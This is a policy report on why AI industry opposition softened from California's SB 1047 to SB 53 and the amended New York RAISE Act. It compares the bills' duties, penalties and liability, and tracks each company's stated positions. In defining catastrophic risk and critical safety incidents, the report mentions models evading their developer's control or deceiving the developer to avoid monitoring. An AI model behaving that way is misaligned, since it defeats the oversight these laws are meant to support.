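# Why industry opposition softened from SB 1047 to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act

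## Which bills are being compared, and how did each end?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are American state bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 despite opposition from most large AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite most of it. Companies that had fought earlier versions praised the results. But the texts had changed a great deal, so judging how far the companies' positions shifted depends on knowing what each version required of them.

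### What a frontier model is

All of these bills apply to frontier models, roughly the largest general-purpose AI models of their day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on foundation models.

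An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Training uses an enormous number of operations to gradually adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. The threshold counts the total number of operations, not their speed. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, while ten thousand such chips running together without a pause would take just under four months. Under SB 53, later fine-tuning also counts towards the total, so a developer can cross the threshold some time after the original training run.

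The count is a proxy for capability. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, explains that the most advanced models at any given time are generally the ones that took the most computation to train. It also acknowledges that this link may weaken, because more efficient training may let a developer build a model capable of catastrophic harm with less computation. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, at 10^25 operations.

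SB 53 addresses rare and very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover copyright, bias or lost jobs, which take up much of the wider debate about AI.

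### SB 1047: passed and vetoed, 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. On 15 August he amended it heavily in response to industry criticism. The amendments removed, among other things, the penalty of perjury and a proposed state division for frontier models. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes 30–9 the next day.

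SB 1047 would have covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Its main requirement was a duty of care, meaning a duty, enforceable in court, to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Before training a model, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol, protect the model against intruders and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

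From 2026, developers would also have had to pay for a yearly audit by a third party to check whether they were complying. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the Attorney General could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

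After a California bill passes both houses, the governor can veto it by returning it unsigned with a message explaining why. Two-thirds of each house can override the veto. An override of the SB 1047 veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and the legislature did not override the veto by the deadline of 30 November 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and whether it handled sensitive data or critical decisions, so even a large model's basic functions would have faced stringent standards.

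Newsom agreed with Wiener that a law was needed. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", he wrote, calling for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he first wanted an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and straight after the veto he convened a group of experts, the Working Group, to provide it.

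Newsom's veto message was a poor guide to what would have to change. He did not criticise SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement or duty of care, yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains none of them. He did criticise using size to decide who is covered, but SB 53 still does so, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and heavier duties that depend on revenue. SB 53 partly addresses his concern about keeping pace with the technology by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions.

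### SB 53: from a side bill to a law, 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence models* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The original version would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and protected employees of AI developers who report serious risks. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, before it included any general requirement for developers to disclose how they manage risk.

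That changed on 9 July, three weeks after the Working Group published its final report. Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the largest companies would now have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Wiener, who called the bill "a work in progress", presented these duties as putting into law what leading developers had already promised voluntarily.

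The next big change came on 5 September, late in the session. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments made to meet opponents' concerns removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Developers would send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from models in internal use, instead of having to publish the assessments. The committee heard the amended bill on 11 September, the Assembly passed it on the 12th, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 on the 13th (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). The final text was public for about a week before the legislature finished voting on it.

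The law's main duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must write and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the protection of model weights from theft, and the risks of models used internally. The law sets no particular safety standard for these matters, but the company must follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not.

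Developers below the revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use; large developers must also summarise their risk assessments. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides local rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025.

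Newsom spoke of "commonsense guardrails" when he signed SB 53, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The think tank Future of Privacy Forum noted in *California’s SB 53* that he also described the bill as a blueprint for other states. The law became operative on 1 January 2026.

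### The RAISE Act: signed first, rewritten afterwards

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The Assembly passed the bill first, and the Senate passed it on 12 June, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025).

The RAISE Act as passed was closer to SB 1047 than to the final version of SB 53. It required developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to keep a safety and security protocol, and barred them from deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* called the later removal of that ban perhaps the most significant change to the bill.

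Hochul held the bill until December. New York's governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot alter its wording, so governors customarily get changes through chapter amendments. If lawmakers agree to the changes the governor wants, she signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a separate bill to make them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) described this as a conditional agreement, in which the governor signs rather than vetoes only if lawmakers immediately revise the bill as she has requested.

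The RAISE Act's signing date is misleading because Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, including its deployment ban, after she and the legislators had agreed on a different version. City & State (2025) reported that her opening proposal for that version was nearly a copy of SB 53. The legislators then restored some stronger provisions.

Lawmakers introduced the amending act in January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* and AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which relied on a client alert from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Neither is an official record, but MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York* also puts the enactment in early 2026.

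The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the RAISE Act's main article, replaces it with a new one, and moves the effective date to 1 January 2027. The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which works out to 19 March 2026. Read literally, the June text, including its deployment ban, was in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement.

Much of the new article repeats SB 53 word for word, including the definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, the New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and must share the cost of running the law. The office can write further rules, a power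 that no agency has over developers' disclosures under SB 53. However, the New York law has no whistleblower protections, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

### The four texts side by side

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers with more than $100 million in computing costs | Same lines as SB 53 |
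| **Main duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Keep a safety protocol; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework |
| **Outside checks** | Yearly third-party audit from 2026 | No audit; large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | No audit, though earlier drafts had one | No audit; same disclosure as SB 53 |
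| **Reporting deadline** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

For a model that cost exactly $100 million in computing, SB 1047's percentage-based penalties come to $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the RAISE Act as passed. For a more expensive model, they would have been higher. SB 53's $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

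## How far did each company's position change, and when?

The companies' positions changed less than their statements at the signings of SB 53 and the RAISE Act suggest. None of the developers that fought SB 1047 in 2024 registered support for SB 53 in 2025. The main change was that they did not oppose SB 53 in their own names, though several trade groups still did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but it had been one of the companies most favorable to SB 1047.

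A company can do more than support or oppose a bill. In California, organisations write to the committee handling a bill, and its staff list them under headings such as support, opposition and "oppose unless amended", which is for groups that ask for changes without rejecting the bill outright. A company can also send a letter of concern, object in private, let a trade group object for it or say nothing. Press reports often describe several of these positions as "opposed", which makes the industry look more united in 2024 than it was.

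### SB 1047 in 2024

Investors ran the loudest campaign against SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter in which start-ups said that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a claim Wiener called "categorically false". Both investors said they were defending small companies, but both also owned stakes in OpenAI.

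Trade groups opposed SB 1047 just as firmly. TechNet was against the bill, and Transformer counted the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress among the groups lobbying against it. Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on a town-hall event with the senator, also lists the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, as an opponent. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on behalf of a coalition of business groups, urged legislators to vote no. The California Chamber called for a national approach and wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. That left it little room to accept an amended version, so its later shift on SB 53 is more significant than a change of tone from a company that had only asked for edits.

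The developers were more divided. In mid-2024 the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed Google as "oppose unless amended", Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed, according to Transformer. Google and Meta seemed firmer in public. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to the explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked in June whether the bill would end the state's technology industry. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) described both companies' positions as unusually strong. But Lovely was defending the bill, and the committee's labels are a better guide to what the two companies had formally asked for.

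OpenAI took no public position on SB 1047 at first, but in mid-August a spokeswoman criticised the bill in the New York Times. The company had told Wiener that serious AI risks were national security matters that the federal government, not the states, should regulate. In a letter to him, it also called the bill a threat to AI's growth. Wiener's amendments of 15 August did not end OpenAI's opposition. Fortune (2024) still counted it among the critics on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill, and reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on it.

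Microsoft's position is less clear. One of its lobbyists told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Yet The Markup (2024) reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta had each sent lawmakers a lengthy letter about the bill, and it treated all three as opponents. The lobbyist probably meant that Microsoft had taken no formal position, though the company may still have had complaints.

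Anthropic asked for extensive changes to SB 1047 in a letter headed "support if amended", and became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of them. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, reported that Anthropic eventually came out in support. A year later, though, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that the company had seen "a good idea at the heart of it" but had "mixed feelings", because precise testing rules could quickly go out of date. Amodei was promoting SB 53 at the time, so he had a reason to stress the contrast between the bills. Still, calling Anthropic's 2024 position an endorsement would overstate it.

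Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should pass SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten counted this as support from xAI. But Musk spoke as a long-standing advocate of AI regulation, so his remark is weak evidence of what xAI's lobbyists would have asked for.

A trade group's position is also poor evidence of what each member wants. In August 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047, but their own positions differed. OpenAI opposed the bill, Google had formally asked for amendments, and Anthropic was negotiating and moving towards support. Transformer gave the same warning, noting that every major AI company either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a group that did.

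### SB 53 before the signing

Wiener turned SB 53 into a general disclosure bill on 9 July 2025. By 12 July three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had objected in writing, including to the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In August OpenAI (2025) wrote to the state about aligning California's rules with federal and global ones. On 27 August Wiener said he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

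Much of what those opponents told Wiener is not public. San Francisco Public Press asked the legislature for records showing who had influenced SB 53. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that dozens of organisations and companies had sent to other committees. It did not release any direct communication with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permits withholding such records but does not require it. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, referred to several unnamed AI companies that had lobbied against the bill. A company that took no public position may therefore have objected in private.

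#### Anthropic's endorsement

Wiener amended SB 53 on Friday 5 September. Anthropic endorsed it the following Monday, becoming the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. It warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Washington to agree on them.

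With only a weekend between the two events, it is tempting to conclude that the amendments won the endorsement. But Anthropic also listed three ways in which it wanted the law to be stronger, and on all three the amendments had just moved the bill in the opposite direction:

- Anthropic worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. The amendments had excluded foundation models below the threshold.
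- It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. The amendments had simplified what developers had to disclose.
- It wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. The amendments had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the bill covered.

Anthropic backed the bill despite some of the amendments. It may have valued other amendments, and Amodei told KQED that he liked the bill's distinction between large and small companies. Or Anthropic may already have decided to support the bill and been waiting for Wiener to settle the text.

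#### The register of 11 September

The best single record of positions before the final votes is the list the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew up for its 11 September hearing. The supporters' list has more than 50 entries, mostly AI safety groups, unions and organisations concerned with children, privacy or consumers. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them.

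The committee listed no frontier developer as an opponent. Google and Meta, whose objections to SB 1047 the Judiciary Committee had recorded, did not appear at all, and neither did IBM, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator. This is the firmest evidence that the large companies' open opposition had faded, because it compares formal positions on two bills rather than remarks to the press. Their absence does not show that they had come to like the bill, since a company could have been content, indifferent or working through a trade group.

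Nine business groups still had objections. Five opposed the bill outright:

- the Chamber of Progress
- the Consumer Technology Association
- the Silicon Valley Leadership Group
- the Business Software Association
- the Los Angeles County Business Federation

The other four took an "oppose unless amended" position. They were the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association.

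The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the previous week. The Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet discussed the 5 September text in a joint letter, so their position was current. Anthropic's was too. The Chamber of Progress later called on Newsom to veto the bill, so its listed position was probably also current. The listed positions of groups such as the Consumer Technology Association are less certain, because these groups may have opposed an earlier version more strongly than the final one.

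The joint letter also shows how far the Chamber of Commerce had moved. In 2024 it had called SB 1047 beyond repair, but in the letter it and its two partners thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for further changes. They wanted him to judge models by their risk rather than the developer's size, and to make clear that a developer was not responsible for a model once an unaffiliated company had substantially modified it. They also wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and at least 60 days to correct a violation. They considered separate whistleblower rules for one industry unnecessary and a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive.

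These complaints are substantial but narrower than the case against SB 1047. The groups were now arguing over the design of a disclosure law. However, "oppose unless amended" meant opposition without the amendments. Wiener did not change the text again, and CCIA joined the Chamber of Progress in asking Newsom for a veto (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

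#### Did OpenAI or Meta support the bill before Newsom signed it?

Neither company endorsed SB 53, and Lima-Strong cited Politico's reporting that neither had "openly championed" it. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, also citing Politico, noted that companies such as OpenAI and Meta had not publicly opposed the bill, though technology lobbying groups resisted it.

Both companies had therefore moved from open criticism of SB 1047 to a position between silence and mild approval on SB 53. Politico's wording does not rule out a friendly remark from either company before 29 September, but neither asked legislators to pass the bill or Newsom to sign it. Anthropic, by contrast, asked California to pass SB 53 while the outcome was still open.

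### What they said when Newsom signed SB 53

Meta told reporters that it "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction", according to Nolan. A spokesperson added that Meta looked forward to working with lawmakers to protect consumers while encouraging innovation. Its reservation was mild and mostly implied, in that praising a light law as balanced left Meta free to oppose a stricter one later.

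OpenAI praised the law mainly as a route to coordination with the federal government. It said it was "pleased" that the law had opened "a critical path toward harmonization" with federal policy, which it considered the most effective approach to AI safety. It also attached a condition, "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a less friendly comment, complaining that state-by-state rules create "friction, duplication, and missed opportunities". *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* presented this as a reaction to California's approach but did not date it. Lehane may have said it before Newsom signed the bill, so it cannot show that OpenAI's view became less favorable afterwards.

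Anthropic was the most enthusiastic. Its co-founder Jack Clark applauded Newsom and said the company was proud to have supported the bill. Clark added in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* that Anthropic had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table". He too had a reservation, saying that federal standards were still "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations".

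Andreessen Horowitz still criticized SB 53, but more mildly than it had criticized SB 1047 in 2024. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that SB 53 contained "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups. But he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, and warned that it could shut out start-ups and entrench the largest companies. He also feared that start-ups would have to comply with 50 different sets of state rules. He called recent talks with Congress about a federal standard encouraging.

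The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had opposed SB 53, said it would keep working with the state to prevent "undue burdens" on innovative companies. No trade group that opposed the bill appears to have reversed its position after it became law.

### What they said when Hochul signed the RAISE Act

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the New York Times they supported New York's RAISE Act. They gave a similar reason, that having similar laws in two large state economies was good for AI policy overall. OpenAI's Lehane said the company still believed a single national standard set by Congress would be best, but he called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction".

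Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the law's alignment with California's as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" but did not comment on any particular duty. The group also described state coordination as valuable in the absence of federal action, which is a weaker claim than saying that states should regulate frontier models.

These statements concerned the deal Hochul had reached with legislators, not the stricter June text she signed that day, so they do not show support for the RAISE Act as passed. Andrews reported that technology lobbying groups had resisted the bill and a political action committee had attacked the earlier version as uninformed and bureaucratic. She did not report a position for Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

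The table below brings the record together. A dash marks a company or group with no reported position.

| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53 before signing | SB 53 after signing | RAISE Act at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Support if amended; warmer after the August amendments | Endorsed it on 8 September | Praise; federal standards still essential | Support |
| **OpenAI** | No public position at first; opposed from mid-August | No endorsement; not on the register | Pleased, "if implemented correctly" | Praise; prefers one national standard |
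| **Meta** | Registered "concerns"; criticised it publicly | No endorsement; not on the register | "A positive step" | – |
| **Google** | Oppose unless amended | Not on the register | – | – |
| **Microsoft** | Officially neutral; preferred a national law | Not on the register | – | – |
| **xAI** | Musk urged California to pass it | Not on the register | – | – |
| **Andreessen Horowitz** | Campaigned against it | Not on the register | Critical, with some praise | – |
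| **Y Combinator** | Campaigned against it | Not on the register | – | – |
| **California Chamber of Commerce** | Strongly opposed | Oppose unless amended | – | – |
| **TechNet** | Opposed | Oppose unless amended | – | – |
| **CCIA** | – | Oppose unless amended; then urged a veto | – | – |
| **Chamber of Progress** | Lobbied against it | Opposed; urged a veto | – | – |
| **Tech:NYC** | – | – | – | Welcomed alignment with California |

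Anthropic moved from conditional support to endorsement. OpenAI moved furthest in tone, from opposing one state bill to praising two state laws, but it did not endorse SB 53 while the outcome was open. Meta changed in a similar way in California. Google stopped registering objections, but there is no sign that it went further. Microsoft had never formally opposed SB 1047, so its absence from the 2025 register is not clearly a change. There is no evidence that xAI softened, since Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024 and the company had no reported position in 2025.

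### Why praise at a signing is weak evidence

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 four days before the Assembly voted, when Newsom had not yet said whether he would sign it. The endorsement could have affected the result, and Anthropic would have shared the blame if the law had turned out badly. Meta and OpenAI praised the law when they could no longer affect whether it was enacted, so they risked very little by doing so.

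The companies also had good reason to be polite. The new law would require them to file reports with the state, and the Attorney General could fine them for breaking it. Newsom was considering several other technology bills at the time, and signed four AI laws in less than a month. A company that expects to keep negotiating with a governor gains little by attacking a bill he has just signed, particularly if it finds the terms acceptable.

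Much of the praise was also for how the laws fit with other regulation, rather than for the duties they impose. OpenAI stressed coordination with Washington when Newsom signed SB 53, and Tech:NYC stressed consistency between states when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. A company could sincerely welcome either and still wish that the first state had never acted. Once one state has a law in force, a second law is easier to comply with if it copies the first.

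Such statements can be mistaken for earlier support. KQED wrote that other AI developers "got behind Wiener's effort" this time, and followed this with Meta's statement from the day of the signing. That statement is evidence of how Meta received the law, but not that Meta had helped it pass.

The praise from Meta and OpenAI is still some evidence that they found SB 53 tolerable. They could have stayed silent, or criticised the law as Andreessen Horowitz did after it was signed. But the praise does not show which changes made the law tolerable to them, or whether they would have said the same about the July version.

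### Three tests for the explanations

Several explanations for the softer opposition are plausible, and most involve something in SB 1047 that SB 53 lacked. Three tests can help tell them apart.

A change in the bill can only explain a change in position that came later. SB 53 already relied on disclosure instead of SB 1047's duty of care when the trade groups sent their letter of 12 July, so that switch alone was evidently not enough to satisfy them. The date of Anthropic's endorsement cannot show which of the recent changes to the bill mattered, if any did, because Wiener had made them together. The Assembly committee grouped those changes under 13 headings, including audits, fines and the revenue threshold.

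Anthropic said that SB 1047 had been too prescriptive, and Amodei gave the same explanation in his interview. This supports explanations based on the bill's content, although companies naturally prefer to give reasons that make them look principled. OpenAI said in 2024 that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks, and it still preferred federal rules when it praised SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Since that preference stayed the same, OpenAI's response must have changed at least partly because of something else, such as a change in the content of the bills or the prospects for a federal law.

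**How did the company treat a similar bill that kept the provision?** The RAISE Act as passed in June is the closest comparison, because it kept a ban on releasing dangerous models and fines of up to $30 million, while SB 53 had no such ban and no fines that large. If a company accepted SB 53 but fought the June text, those differences are likely reasons for its change in position. If it treated the two bills alike, the differences probably mattered less. The comparison has to use what the company said about the June text, because by December Governor Hochul had agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines and bring the law into line with California's, and a company's praise at that point could have been for any of those changes.

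## Did replacing liability with disclosure duties win companies over?

Replacing liability with disclosure duties only partly won companies over. Liability was one of the main objections to SB 1047 in 2024, and it largely dropped out of the debate once SB 53 relied on disclosure instead. But Anthropic, the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53, had asked California in 2024 to make companies liable for catastrophes, and the trade groups kept opposing SB 53 even though it created no such liability. Dropping liability probably did more to reduce opposition from OpenAI and Meta, though neither gave that as a reason when praising the law.

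SB 1047 would have let the state act against a developer before anyone was hurt, and would have made developers pay after a disaster. In the 2024 argument over liability, Andreessen Horowitz objected to both, while Anthropic objected mainly to the state acting early.

### How SB 1047 would have exposed a developer

California's *SB 1047* imposed a duty of care on developers even before they began training a model. A developer had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm, and its safety protocol had to meet that duty if carried out successfully.

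The words "materially enabling" made this duty much wider. A developer could have been at fault for a terrorist's attack if its model had substantially helped the terrorist with the weapon. The bill did exclude harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to them.

Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard, roughly what a careful person would have done in the same position. Until the August amendments, the bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause harm, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. That was closer to a promise about the outcome. Under the final wording, a developer whose model contributed to a disaster could have defended itself by showing that it had been careful.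 Courts would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

If the Attorney General believed that a developer had broken the law, the next step was a civil lawsuit. The Attorney General could ask the court for:

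- a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation
- damages, including punitive damages
- an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it
- legal fees.

The percentage penalty applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that published its protocol a month late, with no harm to anyone, would have risked an injunction and legal fees but not the penalty. Because an injunction didn't require harm or an imminent threat, it was the state's main way to act before harm occurred.

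SB 1047 would also have barred developers from using contracts to shift this liability onto their customers. If a group of companies had structured itself to escape liability unreasonably, a court could have held every company in it responsible for the full amount.

### Could a developer have gone to jail?

SB 1047 would not have made a developer criminally liable for someone else's misuse of its model. The claim that it would came from a requirement that was in the bill until mid-August 2024. Developers would have had to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury (the crime of deliberately lying in a sworn statement), which critical harms a model might cause and how far their safety protocol might fall short.

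Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited this certificate to defend its talk of criminal liability in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August. The firm accepted that perjury has to be wilful, but argued that company officers would have to make judgement calls about which risks to include and might be prosecuted for leaving out a dire but unlikely consequence. It also predicted that lawyers would tell start-ups to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative.

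The prediction about defensive paperwork is plausible. The prosecution argument is weaker, because the crime would have been an officer's own false statement. An officer who honestly misjudged a risk would not have been lying, and a customer's misuse of the model would not have made its developer a criminal. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the jail claim misleading.

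Even Anthropic, which was open to supporting the bill, had asked for the references to perjury to be removed because they were not essential to the bill's purpose. Wiener removed the perjury penalty on 15 August. The text the legislature passed two weeks later still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury, and its penalties were civil. The jail claim may have had some basis in early August, but it had none by the time Newsom vetoed the bill.

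### What SB 53 punishes

SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care. The California Legislature instead made a large frontier developer liable to a fine if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
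- fails to follow its own framework.

A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller developers that neglect their lighter duties.

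Suppose a frontier model helps someone kill several hundred people. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the developer's protocol was inadequate. SB 53 would instead require the Attorney General to find a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken commitment, so a developer that had published a weak framework, followed it and reported the deaths on time would owe nothing under that law.

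SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because its fines do not depend on harm. A developer that published a document a month late could be fined under SB 53, even though it would have escaped SB 1047's percentage penalty.

### What ordinary negligence law still covers

Developers remain liable under other laws. Under SB 53, the new duties add to existing ones and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. SB 1047 contained a similar clause. An injured person can therefore still sue a developer for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the earlier bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, cites section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code, which generally makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The injured person would normally have to show that the developer owed them a duty, fell short of it and so caused the injury.

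It is uncertain how often such a claim would succeed. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that developers' existing liability was limited, because contracts govern most uses of software and often prevent customers from suing in negligence over purely financial losses. Those limits would give developers little protection against a stranger who suffers a physical injury and never signed a contract. But if a terrorist used the model in an attack, the developer could argue that the terrorist was responsible.

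SB 1047 addressed this by covering harms that a model "materially enabled". SB 53 leaves the question to the courts, though its disclosure rules could affect the answer. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. An injured person's lawyer could show that the developer skipped a safeguard it had promised, or that it lacked one that every comparable company used. A careful developer could use the same documents in its defence.

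SB 1047 would have required courts to treat these comparisons as relevant, whereas under SB 53 a lawyer has to persuade the court that they are. The companies that accepted SB 53 can therefore still be held liable for negligence, but they avoided a law that would have defined their duty more clearly and tasked the Attorney General with enforcing it.

### What the penalties come to

The table below compares the maximum penalties under the four texts. The SB 1047 penalties are calculated for a model with $100 million in computing costs, the bill's threshold.

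| | First violation | Later violation | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | $10 million | $30 million | 2%, then 6% |
| **RAISE Act as passed** | $10 million | $30 million | 2%, then 6% |
| **SB 53** | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
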